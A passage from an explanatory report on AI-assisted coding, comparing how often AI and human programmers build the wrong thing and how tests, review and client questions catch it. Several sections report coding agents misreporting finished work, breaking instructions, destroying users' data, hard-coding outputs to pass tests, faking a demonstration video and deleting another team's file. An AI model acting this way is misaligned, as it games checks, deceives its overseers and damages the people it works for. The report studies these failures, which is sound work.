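Faros and DORA also disagree about whether good engineering practices offer protection. DORA says AI makes strong teams stronger and weak teams weaker, and Honeycomb credits its own practices with preventing any spectacular failure. Faros found the same deterioration in companies with strong practices as in the rest. Neither side's evidence is strong enough to settle the question, because DORA relies on people's impressions and Faros has no comparison group.

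The same Faros article describes a survey of 200 technology leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In the survey, 94% rated AI code above human code at review, while 78% said that incidents in live use had increased. Both impressions could be accurate if AI code looks good to reviewers and fails later, or if it is better but there is much more of it.

Some early problems seem to have eased. CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software, looked at more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that success rates on teams' main branches, the shared versions of their code, had recovered from a five-year low. These runs test code before release, so they don't show how many defects reached users.

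### The Amazon outages

The best-known outages linked to AI-assisted changes are Amazon's. In early March 2026, its shopping site and app failed for some customers, who couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

On 10 March, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon hadn't yet fully established safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported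 that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reported a week after the meeting that Amazon had also said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with the agent's wrong advice, unless only the engineer's decision to follow it counts as the cause.

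The two sides also disagree about Amazon's response. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* says that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, while Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. The article also mentions two outages in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon called these "extremely limited" and said that one affected a single service in parts of mainland China and that the other apparently had no effect that customers would notice.

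Public evidence therefore shows that AI advice played a part in at least one incident, and that an internal document at first treated AI-assisted changes as part of a wider pattern. It doesn't show that AI-written code brought down the shop. The wiki incident also shows that AI can contribute to an outage when a person acts on its bad advice, even if they use none of its code. Studies of AI-written code would miss such cases.

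To show that AI makes outages more likely, a company would need to find that AI-assisted changes cause a larger share of outages than their share of all comparable changes. Even a confirmed list of outages involving AI-assisted changes wouldn't be enough. If 75% of the company's changes are AI-assisted and all changes are equally risky, about 75% of the outages caused by changes will involve AI.

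### Suppliers that build software for clients

None of these studies looks separately at agencies, outsourcing firms or government suppliers, and none compares the defects clients received before and after their supplier adopted AI. The car manufacturer's logs are the closest thing to a company's own defect count, but that company was developing software for itself.

Results may well differ at a supplier. Honeycomb runs the software it writes, so its engineers see incidents themselves and can withdraw a faulty change within minutes. A supplier may hand over a large release every few weeks to a client who runs it on their own machines. A large release contains many changes, so it is more likely than a small one to include at least one serious defect. The supplier may also never see the client's incident records.

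A fixed contract also limits how many defects extra output can add. If the clinics order ten features and defects per feature stay the same, they receive the same number of defects however fast the supplier works.

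## How often does AI-written code do something other than what was wanted?

Nobody has yet measured how many intent errors reach clients in AI-written code, or shown that there are more of them than in hand-written code. The best evidence comes from logs of developers working with coding agents before delivery. In these logs, developers objected more often to agents breaking instructions or misreading requests than to faulty code. Studies of human programmers attribute about 5% to nearly 50% of faults to misunderstood or poor requirements, so the AI figures are well within the human range.

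### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with agents on 1,639 public projects. About 14,800 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories alongside the code, and took place between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to share in early 2026.

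The researchers looked for episodes of pushback, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 possible episodes, checked each against quotations from the log, and kept 16,118. Two researchers read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The model also labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, and 84% of its labels matched the researchers' labels on a sample of 100.

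| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
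| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes had more than one label. "Code editor" means the agent worked inside the program where the developer edits code. On the command line, developers type requests into a text window and usually hand over larger jobs.

Many of the instruction violations did not affect how the finished software behaves. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. Other violations did harm. One developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud settings destroyed existing users' data.

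"Misread what the developer wanted" is the closest label to a bug of intent. In one episode, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled and called that pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. In 44.1% of the misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer's request left out something important. But the label also covers misread questions. Another developer asked why one slide was in landscape, and the agent changed the slide's shape instead of explaining. The developer had wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape.

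All of these episodes concern what the developer wanted. A developer who has misunderstood the client has no reason to object to code that matches the misunderstanding, so the logs can't show where developers misunderstood their clients.

Tang and colleagues found 13.2 episodes per 100 developer messages in code editors and 5.1 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly four misreadings per 100 messages in editors and one on the command line. For faulty code, the estimates are three in editors and 0.4 on the command line. One command-line message may ask for a whole feature, while a message in an editor may concern a few lines, so the lower command-line rates don't mean that those agents were more reliable.

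A broader definition of pushback gives a much higher rate. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied about 6,000 command-line sessions and, according to Tang and colleagues, found pushback in 41% of turns. Yet an AI model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of 50 or more, which the researchers take to mean that agents generally do what users ask. Both results can be true if developers correct an agent several times and end up with what they wanted. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects details but keeps the same goal. Users who mainly changed their minds accounted for only 4.6% of the sessions in which users left the coding to the agent, so changes of mind probably don't explain most of the corrections in those sessions.

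### Why these aren't shares of all errors

Chat logs can overstate the share of an agent's errors that come from misreading requests. A developer who notices a wrong variable name will often just correct it without mentioning it in the chat. When an agent builds the wrong kind of page, the developer is more likely to say so, since the agent will have to redo the work. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and it could be large. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 coding errors and misreads 30 requests, and the developer mentions 20% of the coding errors and 90% of the misreadings. The log then contains 20 coding errors and 27 misreadings, so misreadings make up 57% of the errors in the log but only 23% of those the agent made.

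Errors of any type that nobody noticed during the session are also missing. The clinics' faulty date calculation would probably be one of them, because it works on most days of the month.

The episodes also aren't a count of delivered defects. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was extra work for the developer and less trust in the agent. In 8.5%, the agent damaged the code or some other part of the system, nearly always in a way that was easy to reverse. The logs rarely show how an episode ended. When they do, the developer had usually told the agent to fix the problem, and the client never saw it.

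### Are logic bugs receding faster than bugs of intent?

If AI is getting better at coding faster than it is getting better at understanding people, the share of logic bugs should fall. Tang and colleagues have some evidence for this from February 2025 to April 2026. The number of episodes per developer message fell significantly over that time, by about 0.8 per 100 messages each month. The mix of errors changed too:

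| Share of episodes | All sessions | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Fell | Fell | Fell, not significant |
| Misread intent | Fell | Rose, not significant | Rose, not significant |
| Broken instructions | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Misreported work | Rose | Rose, not significant | Rose, not significant |

The share of episodes with misread intent fell overall, but not within code editors or on the command line taken separately. The overall share fell because command-line sessions, which had a lower share of misreadings, made up more of the data in later months. This shift also exaggerates the overall fall in faulty code, which was much rarer on the command line. But the share of faulty code also fell significantly within code editors, so the shift can't explain the whole fall.

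The growth of command-line sessions probably also accounts for part of the fall in episodes per message. But even a complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by only about 8 episodes per 100 messages, and the fitted trend falls by about 12 over the whole period, so agents or the people using them seem to have improved.

Misreadings remained a steady share of a falling total, so they became rarer too. To use invented numbers, if episodes fall from 100 to 50 per 1,000 messages and the share of misreadings stays at 28%, misreadings fall from 28 to 14. If the share of faulty code drops from 20% to 12%, episodes of faulty code fall from 20 to 6. In the editor data, both problems likewise became rarer and faulty code declined faster, which gives some support to the claim that logic bugs are receding faster than bugs of intent.

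The support is weaker than it looks, because some logic bugs may now be counted under another label. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked, and the agent answered that all ten tasks were complete. The feature then failed because the database lacked a column it needed. That is a logic bug, but the episode's only label is "misreported its own work". If agents now claim success more often, developers may object to the false claim instead of the bug, and the label for faulty code will become less common even if the code is no better. Across all sessions, the share of misreported work did rise.

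Developers may also have changed what they ask for. An agent given twenty standing rules has more chances to break one than an agent given two. A developer who trusts an agent with larger jobs leaves more details unstated, which could keep misreadings common even as agents get better at interpreting requests. The logs can't separate these changes from changes in the models.

An earlier comparison of weaker and stronger models suggests the opposite. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 faulty Python functions written by three early models. "Misinterpretation", where the code departs from what the prompt asks for, accounted for 24.11% of the labels for PanGu-Coder, 22.84% for CodeGen and 15.03% for Codex, the strongest of the three. This Codex was an early OpenAI model, not the present-day agent. Its most common fault was overlooking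 an unusual case, at 23.53%.

Misinterpretations were cruder then. One prompt asked for a function that converts a number to a string using a given alphabet, and PanGu-Coder's version used the number to pick one character from the alphabet. The prompt was clear enough, but the model didn't follow it. Models may have improved faster at following clear descriptions than at guessing what vague ones leave out.

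### Requirements that nobody stated

Researchers can measure how well models guess what a user wants if they decide in advance what that is. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) adapted 49 small programming problems from HumanEval+, a public test set. For each problem, they wrote a full description, removed some of its requirements, and gave the model only the shortened version and one example test. They turned the removed requirements into hidden tests.

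The full description of one task is to return the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order. The shortened version is "Return the unique elements in a list." In the example test, the input is −2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and the correct output is −2, 4, 6. Because the input is already in order, the example doesn't show that the output must be sorted. In the hidden test, the input is −2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3 and the correct output is −2, 0, 3, 5. A program that keeps the original order returns −2, 0, 5, 3 and fails.

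Haing and colleagues call their measure the Intent Violation Rate:

Intent Violation Rate = solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden one ÷ all solutions that pass the stated test

Each model wrote five solutions per problem. If four pass the stated test and three of those fail a hidden test, the rate for that problem is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. The fifth solution doesn't count because it didn't do what the prompt explicitly asked for. The overall rate is the average across problems, leaving out those where no solution passed the stated test.

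| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent Violation Rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Problems with a rate of exactly 0% or 100% | 45 of 47 | 42 of 46 |

The intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that either model is better. In the sorting problem, every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden one.

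These rates are less alarming than they would otherwise be, because nobody could have guessed some of the hidden requirements. One shortened prompt asks for a sorted copy of a list. The full description requires ascending order if the first and last numbers add up to an odd number, and descending order if they add up to an even one. Another prompt asks for a function that swaps capital and small letters, and the hidden requirement is to reverse the text if it contains no letters. An experienced programmer given either prompt would fail the hidden test, as the models did. If a third of the problems were like this, even an ideal programmer would have an Intent Violation Rate of about 33%.

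Haing and colleagues argue that the many rates of 0% and 100% show violations to be systematic rather than random. They are systematic, but we would also expect such rates if the missing information decides the outcome. The attempts at a problem all pass or all fail, depending on whether the usual solution happens to meet the hidden requirement. For example, another problem is to find the prime factors of a number, with a hidden requirement that they be in ascending order. The usual method finds them in that order anyway, and all the solutions passed.

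The experiment had no human baseline, so it can't show whether AI guesses worse than people do. Testing that would require giving programmers the same shortened prompts. Ideally, several people would judge which hidden requirements were reasonable, because one person defined them here. The models also couldn't ask questions, as a developer or an agent could in a real project. Because HumanEval+ is public, the models may have seen the full descriptions in training, which would make them look better at guessing than they are.

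Whether code counts as a violation also depends on what the particular user wanted. Haing and colleagues penalised models for not sorting a list. Tambon and colleagues counted it as a bug when Codex did sort one, because the prompt had asked only for a program's option names, separated by spaces. More recently, a developer had to fix a polling app after GitHub Copilot put the answer options in alphabetical order. A model that always sorted would avoid the first problem but cause the other two.

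### What developers blame on AI

The polling app comes from *AI-Generated Code Issues*, in which Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in real projects. They searched commit descriptions from January 2022 to October 2025 for faults that developers blamed on an AI tool, and confirmed 230 of the 914 commits they found. Most of the others were false matches, such as fixes for bugs that an AI had found, and the rest were duplicates or no longer available.

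The researchers also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, and found faults in 453 of the 1,863 exchanges. They then interviewed 20 people who use AI for coding. From all this they compiled a list of 87 types of issue. Functional errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing, made up 38.8% of the cases, and code that failed to build or run made up about a quarter.

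The list sorts faults by what was wrong with the code, so it has no category for misunderstandings. The unwanted alphabetical order, for example, counts as a wrong algorithm. The researchers also recorded why a fault had occurred when the reason was clear, as it was in 186 cases. Incomplete requirements caused 43 of these and ambiguous ones caused 24, or 36% together. In another 24 cases, about 13%, the AI had ignored an instruction. All 20 interviewees admitted that their own prompts had caused some of the problems.

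The researchers deliberately picked conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised for something, and nobody knows how much faultless code the same tools produced, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often AI code misses the developer's intent. The counts also varied by stage, with 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong approach in conversations but only 7 in commits, probably because developers rarely commit code that is obviously wrong.

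Some faults came from dropping a stated requirement rather than misunderstanding it. One developer asked ChatGPT to add a function to a program, and it did. When the developer later asked it to cover more types of data, the new version left the function out. This is an instruction violation because the developer had stated the requirement and the AI had already met it once. Sixteen of the interviewees said AI tools leave out requested features.

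Opinions differed on whether people make the same errors. Eight of the 20 thought that many AI faults resemble human ones, although almost all had also seen faults they considered specific to AI. Three compared AI's faults to a junior developer's.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI tools in 2025 and found a discount bug much like the online shop's. The rule was 10% off orders over $40, but an agent might apply it only to individual items costing more than $40, so a customer buying three $20 items would get no discount. The group lists misapplied business rules as one of nine common failure patterns, but doesn't say how often each occurred.

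### How often do human programmers misunderstand?

Human programmers also build the wrong thing. In *Software Errors and Complexity*, Basili and Perricone (1982) studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. Programmers filled in a form giving the reason for each change they made. According to the forms, 48% of 215 errors came from incorrect or misinterpreted requirements or specifications. The paper cites a similar figure, 46%, from Albert Endres's earlier study of operating systems.

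That program was unusual for the team because it was a new kind of application, its requirements kept changing, and the programmers had adapted many parts from older projects. On a more typical project by the same organisation, where the programmers knew the application well and the requirements were more stable, most errors were in the design of a single component. The share of errors that come from misunderstandings can therefore vary a great deal even within one organisation.

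Perry and Stieg found a much lower figure at AT&T in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (1992). They asked developers about the problems reported while testing one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. Faults in the requirements accounted for 4.9% of the reports. But nearly half of all the reports were duplicates, turned out not to be problems, or concerned the test equipment. Requirements faults made up about 15% of the faults in requirements, design and coding.

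The two researchers then asked about the underlying causes of the design and coding faults. Incomplete or ambiguous requirements caused 7.4% of these faults, and incomplete or ambiguous designs caused another 35%. A programmer who builds the wrong thing because the design was unclear has misunderstood what a colleague wanted, so poor communication caused either 7% or 42% of the faults, depending on whether we count unclear designs.

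| Source | What the percentage covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and Stieg | Problem reports that concerned requirements | 4.9% |
| Perry and Stieg | Design and coding faults caused by unclear or incomplete requirements | 7.4% |
| Perry and Stieg | The same, including unclear or incomplete designs | 42.4% |
| Basili and Perricone | Errors from incorrect or misinterpreted requirements or specifications | 48% |
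| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which an agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Tufano and colleagues | AI faults of known cause that came from incomplete or ambiguous prompts | 36% |

These figures don't show that AI misunderstands more often than people do. Even if the two shares matched exactly, we would learn little about how many misunderstandings there were, because the share also depends on the number of other errors. For example, if a tool halved the number of logic bugs but left the number of intent bugs unchanged, intent bugs would make up a larger share even though clients received no more of them.

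The figures for human programmers also mix misunderstandings with requirements that were wrong. Jones (2021), in *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, estimates that errors in requirements make up about 20% of all defects. One example is the year 2000 problem, which Jones traces to an explicit request by users, not to a coding bug. The programmers intended to store years as two digits, and their clients had asked for it.

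The programmers' forms may be unreliable too. Basili and Weiss (1982) warn in *A Methodology for Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data* that as much as half of such data may be wrong unless researchers check it with the programmers during collection. For the satellite program, a supervisor and the researchers checked the forms, but nobody interviewed the programmers. At AT&T, developers answered from memory up to nine months after fixing a fault, and managers didn't let the researchers check the answers.

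Human errors found late are often omissions. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) found that most errors that survived until late in development involved missing logic, where the code was simpler than the problem required. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) traced most safety-related functional faults in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software to people not recognising or understanding a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing from the documents. In a NASA (2023) review of 55 serious aerospace software incidents, absent code accounted for 40% of the errors, including missing requirements and situations nobody had anticipated.

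Misunderstandings can also take much longer to fix than other errors. In the two new parts of the satellite program with the most errors, Basili and Perricone attributed eight errors to misunderstood or incorrect requirements, which took an estimated 32 hours each to correct, and four to other causes, which took an estimated half an hour each. Twelve errors are too few for a general rule, but Perry and Stieg also found that faults caused by ambiguous requirements took the longest to fix. A small change in the number of bugs of intent could therefore matter more to a supplier than a large change in the number of logic bugs.

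## Why do tests and code review miss bugs of intent, and what catches them?

A test checks code against somebody's idea of what the code should do. If that idea rests on the same misunderstanding as the code, the test passes. Code review has the same weakness when the reviewer knows only what the author wrote about the change. Catching a bug of intent requires a separate source of information about what the client wants. This is usually the client, but it can also be an older program that already does the job.

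### Tests built on the same misreading

Suppose the online shop's developer asks a coding agent for "10% off orders over 100 euros", and the agent takes this to mean the total after tax. The agent writes code that gives a discount on an order of 90 euros before tax and a test that checks for that discount, so the test passes. The test would fail if the code took off 90% instead of 10%, but it can't reveal that the owner meant the price before tax. Human developers who test their own code run the same risk.

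Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a supplier misreads 10% of the features it builds, and tests based on a separate, correct reading catch 80% of these. Then 2% of features reach the client with a bug of intent. Now suppose that 90% of the misread features get tests built on the same misreading, which catch nothing. That lets through 9% of all features, plus a fifth of the remaining 1%, or 9.2% in total. In general:

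share that escapes = m × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − d))

Here m is the share of features misread, s is the share of those whose tests rest on the same misreading, and d is the share of misread features that independent tests catch. With s at 90%, raising d to 100% would lower the total only from 9.2% to 9%. Lowering s to 50% without changing d would lower the total to 6%.

When one AI model writes both the code and the tests, a large share of its misreadings probably appear in both. In Haing and colleagues' experiment, a model's working solutions to a problem nearly always either all met the unstated requirements or all failed to. Asking the same model for tests in a fresh session would therefore often produce the same reading.

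AI-written tests may also be shallow. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that people who care about testing rate the tests AI writes by default between worthless and marginally useful. A compiler engineer told Luu that the tests seem "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". These are opinions, though from people with a lot of testing experience.

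### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Wrong code can pass even independent tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, an AI agent gets a description of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code). The project's own developers wrote the tests used to check the patch. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites research on three AI systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

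*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why tests accept wrong patches. Some tests never run part of the code that the patch affects, while others run it but accept a result that only looks right. The researchers strengthen the tests by creating wrong patches that pass them, then adding tests that reject those patches. This method requires a patch already known to be right, which a supplier building a new feature doesn't have.

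Tests can also miss a violation of an explicit requirement. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes such a requirement and a sample patch that fixes the bug and passes the functional test but violates the requirement. A supplier that ran only the functional test would accept that patch.

The research organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, review 296 AI patches from three of the SWE-bench projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model whose patches they accepted on 34% of tasks would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR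 concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

Most of that half can't be counted as bugs of intent. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor. The first reason covers both logic bugs and bugs of intent. Poor quality includes ignoring a project's conventions, which maintainers care about but may not mention in the problem description. Rejections for poor quality also help explain why METR's figure is so much higher than 7.8%, which covers only patches that behave wrongly.

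The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer would normally revise a patch after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that one reviewer's opinion is an imperfect guide to what a project wants.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject other correct solutions. This seems to have been less common in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

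### How much AI code do people review?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 84% had no recorded human review, including 61.4% that had no recorded review by either a human or an AI. The rest of the 84% were reviewed only by an AI. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cited the 61.4% figure as the share without a recorded human review.

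| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | Humans, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least partly by a person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

"Projects with both" are those with both agent and human pull requests in the data. In these projects, people took part in reviewing agent pull requests about as often as human ones, so the high overall figure mostly reflects which projects the agents worked in.

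People's comments in those reviews differed more. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). But a developer may have read the agent's code carefully before submitting it, which leaves no record.

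Human review of agents' code became more common in public projects between mid-2025 and early 2026. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. But Faros found that merges without review increased in companies.

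The developer who had asked the agent for the change was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether this developer counts as independent. It makes sense to count them as independent for logic bugs, because they didn't write the code, but not for a misunderstanding between client and developer, because the developer shares the mistake.

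People also need more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code, 11.8% more in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had. The lower merge rate doesn't show that AI reviewers miss more defects, because people may have paid less attention to the pull requests they left to AI. The study did find that many of the AI comments on rejected changes were noise.

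An AI reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether the code looks right, but not whether it does what somebody wanted. The developer with the bus app, writing for O'Reilly, used an AI tool to derive requirements for Gson, a widely used Java library, partly from years of discussions among its users. The tool checked the code against those requirements and found that Gson accepted duplicate entries if the first one was empty. The project merged the fix. The developer built the tool and chose the example, so this example shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

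### Agents that cheat

An agent that understands the request can also write wrong code that passes the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose a test for the shop checks that an order of 200 euros costs 180 before tax. An agent that can't get the discount to work might add a line that returns 180 whenever the price is 200. The test passes, but an order of 300 euros gets no discount.

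This kind of cheating is easier to catch than a misreading. A second test with an order of 300 euros would expose the special line. Code that consistently applies the wrong threshold would pass that test too. A test would catch that error only if someone who knows what the owner meant supplied the right answer for an order of 90 euros.

Agents can fake other evidence too. In 2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the commit that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before one commit and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had made the video in an artificial browser set-up designed to show the failure.

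How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts the rate at 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

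A supplier can't treat these rates as the share of its features that contain a cheat, because Gray Swan's definition also covers other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios are also designed specifically to find cheating, which may be rarer in ordinary work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, and only 45 involve tampering with tests. But nobody has verified these reports, and users may not notice that an agent has changed a test.

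### Asking the client

The simplest remedy is to ask the client. The question "Before or after tax?" would have settled the shop's discount in a few seconds. But questions take up the client's time and patience, and some developers in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied objected to agents that kept asking for confirmation. Asking also helps only if the developer or agent notices that something is unclear. Nobody has measured how many intent errors reach clients, so the number that such questions prevent is unknown.

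TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, looks for the useful questions automatically. An AI model writes several versions of a program, and the tool searches for inputs on which their results differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed result, and the user answers yes, no or undefined.

For example, a user asks for code that finds the elements two lists share. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], TiCoder proposes the answer [2, 2]. The user rejects this because each shared element should appear only once, and the tool discards the versions of the code that keep repeats. Approved examples remain as tests for later changes.

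In an experiment with 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The effect is large, but the sample was small and the tasks were short, self-contained problems. Sampling many versions of a whole feature would take much more computation.

TiCoder also depends on the versions disagreeing. If all of them check the total after tax, they all give the discount on a 90-euro order, and the tool has no disagreement to show the developer. If the developer who answers has misunderstood the client, they will approve the wrong example. A supplier could avoid this second problem by asking the client to check the examples. The shop's owner can say whether a 90-euro order should get a discount without knowing any programming.

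An early demonstration gives the client a similar chance to object, but it takes the client's time, and the supplier may have to discard some of the work. It reveals a misunderstanding only if it includes a case where the two readings differ. Suppose the code wrongly gives a discount on 5% of the shop's orders. If the owner watches ten orders chosen at random, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the owner still has to notice the error. Choosing to show an order of 90 euros would work much better, but the supplier has to suspect the ambiguity first.

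### Formal specifications and independent tests

A formal specification states what a program must do in a notation a computer can check. For the shop, one rule might be that if the price before tax is 100 euros or less, the customer pays exactly 1.2 times that price. A program can check this rule every time the code runs. With more effort, special tools can prove that the code follows the rule for every possible order, whereas a test covers only the orders somebody chose.

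AI models can write these rules from ordinary descriptions. Lahiri reports that AI-written rules caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an older automatic method had missed. Another system, 3DGen, turned written internet standards into formal specifications and then into verified code for 20 network formats. It started from detailed public documents, which most clients can't provide.

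A proof shows only that code matches its specification, so if the specification is wrong, the proven code will be wrong for the client too. For example, if a discount rule is mistakenly written as "including tax", code proven to match it will give customers a discount the client didn't want. The client would have to check the rule, but few clients can read the notation. Lahiri suggests explaining formal rules to users in ordinary language, but describes this kind of interaction as largely unexplored.

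Acceptance tests written by someone other than the code's author address shared misreadings more directly. In the earlier calculation, they lower s, the share of misread features whose tests rest on the same mistake. They require a second person to study the request and work out the right answers, and how much they help depends on where that person gets their information. A tester who works from the developer's notes will repeat the developer's misunderstanding, and two people who read the same ambiguous sentence may both choose the usual meaning. The tests are most independent when the client writes the expected results, or when the tester talks to the client separately and hasn't seen the code.

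Even then, the tests cover only a sample of cases, and faulty code can pass independent tests, as wrong patches did in SWE-bench Verified.

### Porting Bun: an old program as the standard

A supplier has a far more complete source of right answers when the new software replaces a program that already works. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. In May 2026, Claude rewrote the program in 11 days under Sumner's supervision.

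Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust deliberately stayed close to the original and changed as little behaviour as possible. If it was unclear what a piece of code should do, the answer was usually in the Zig version. Bun's existing tests made about a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. They also predated the Rust code, so they couldn't contain a misreading introduced during the port.

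For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found that it would free the same memory twice. A reviewer can find a logic bug like this without asking what a client wants.

Evidence about faults after the port is limited. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, has used the Rust version in Claude Code since 17 June. Sumner says startup was 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in an installed copy of Claude Code, though Bun's latest regular release in mid-July still dated from May. Sumner's remark suggests that the port caused no widespread failures in Claude Code, but it isn't a defect count, and Claude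 Code may not use every part of Bun.

Luu describes a similar advantage at Centaur, which designed Intel-compatible processors. About 1,000 machines constantly ran tests, most of them newly generated at random, and colleagues didn't routinely review one another's code. Luu says fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. Random testing works especially well when testers can get the right answer for any input, and Centaur could largely get it from Intel's existing chips and manuals.

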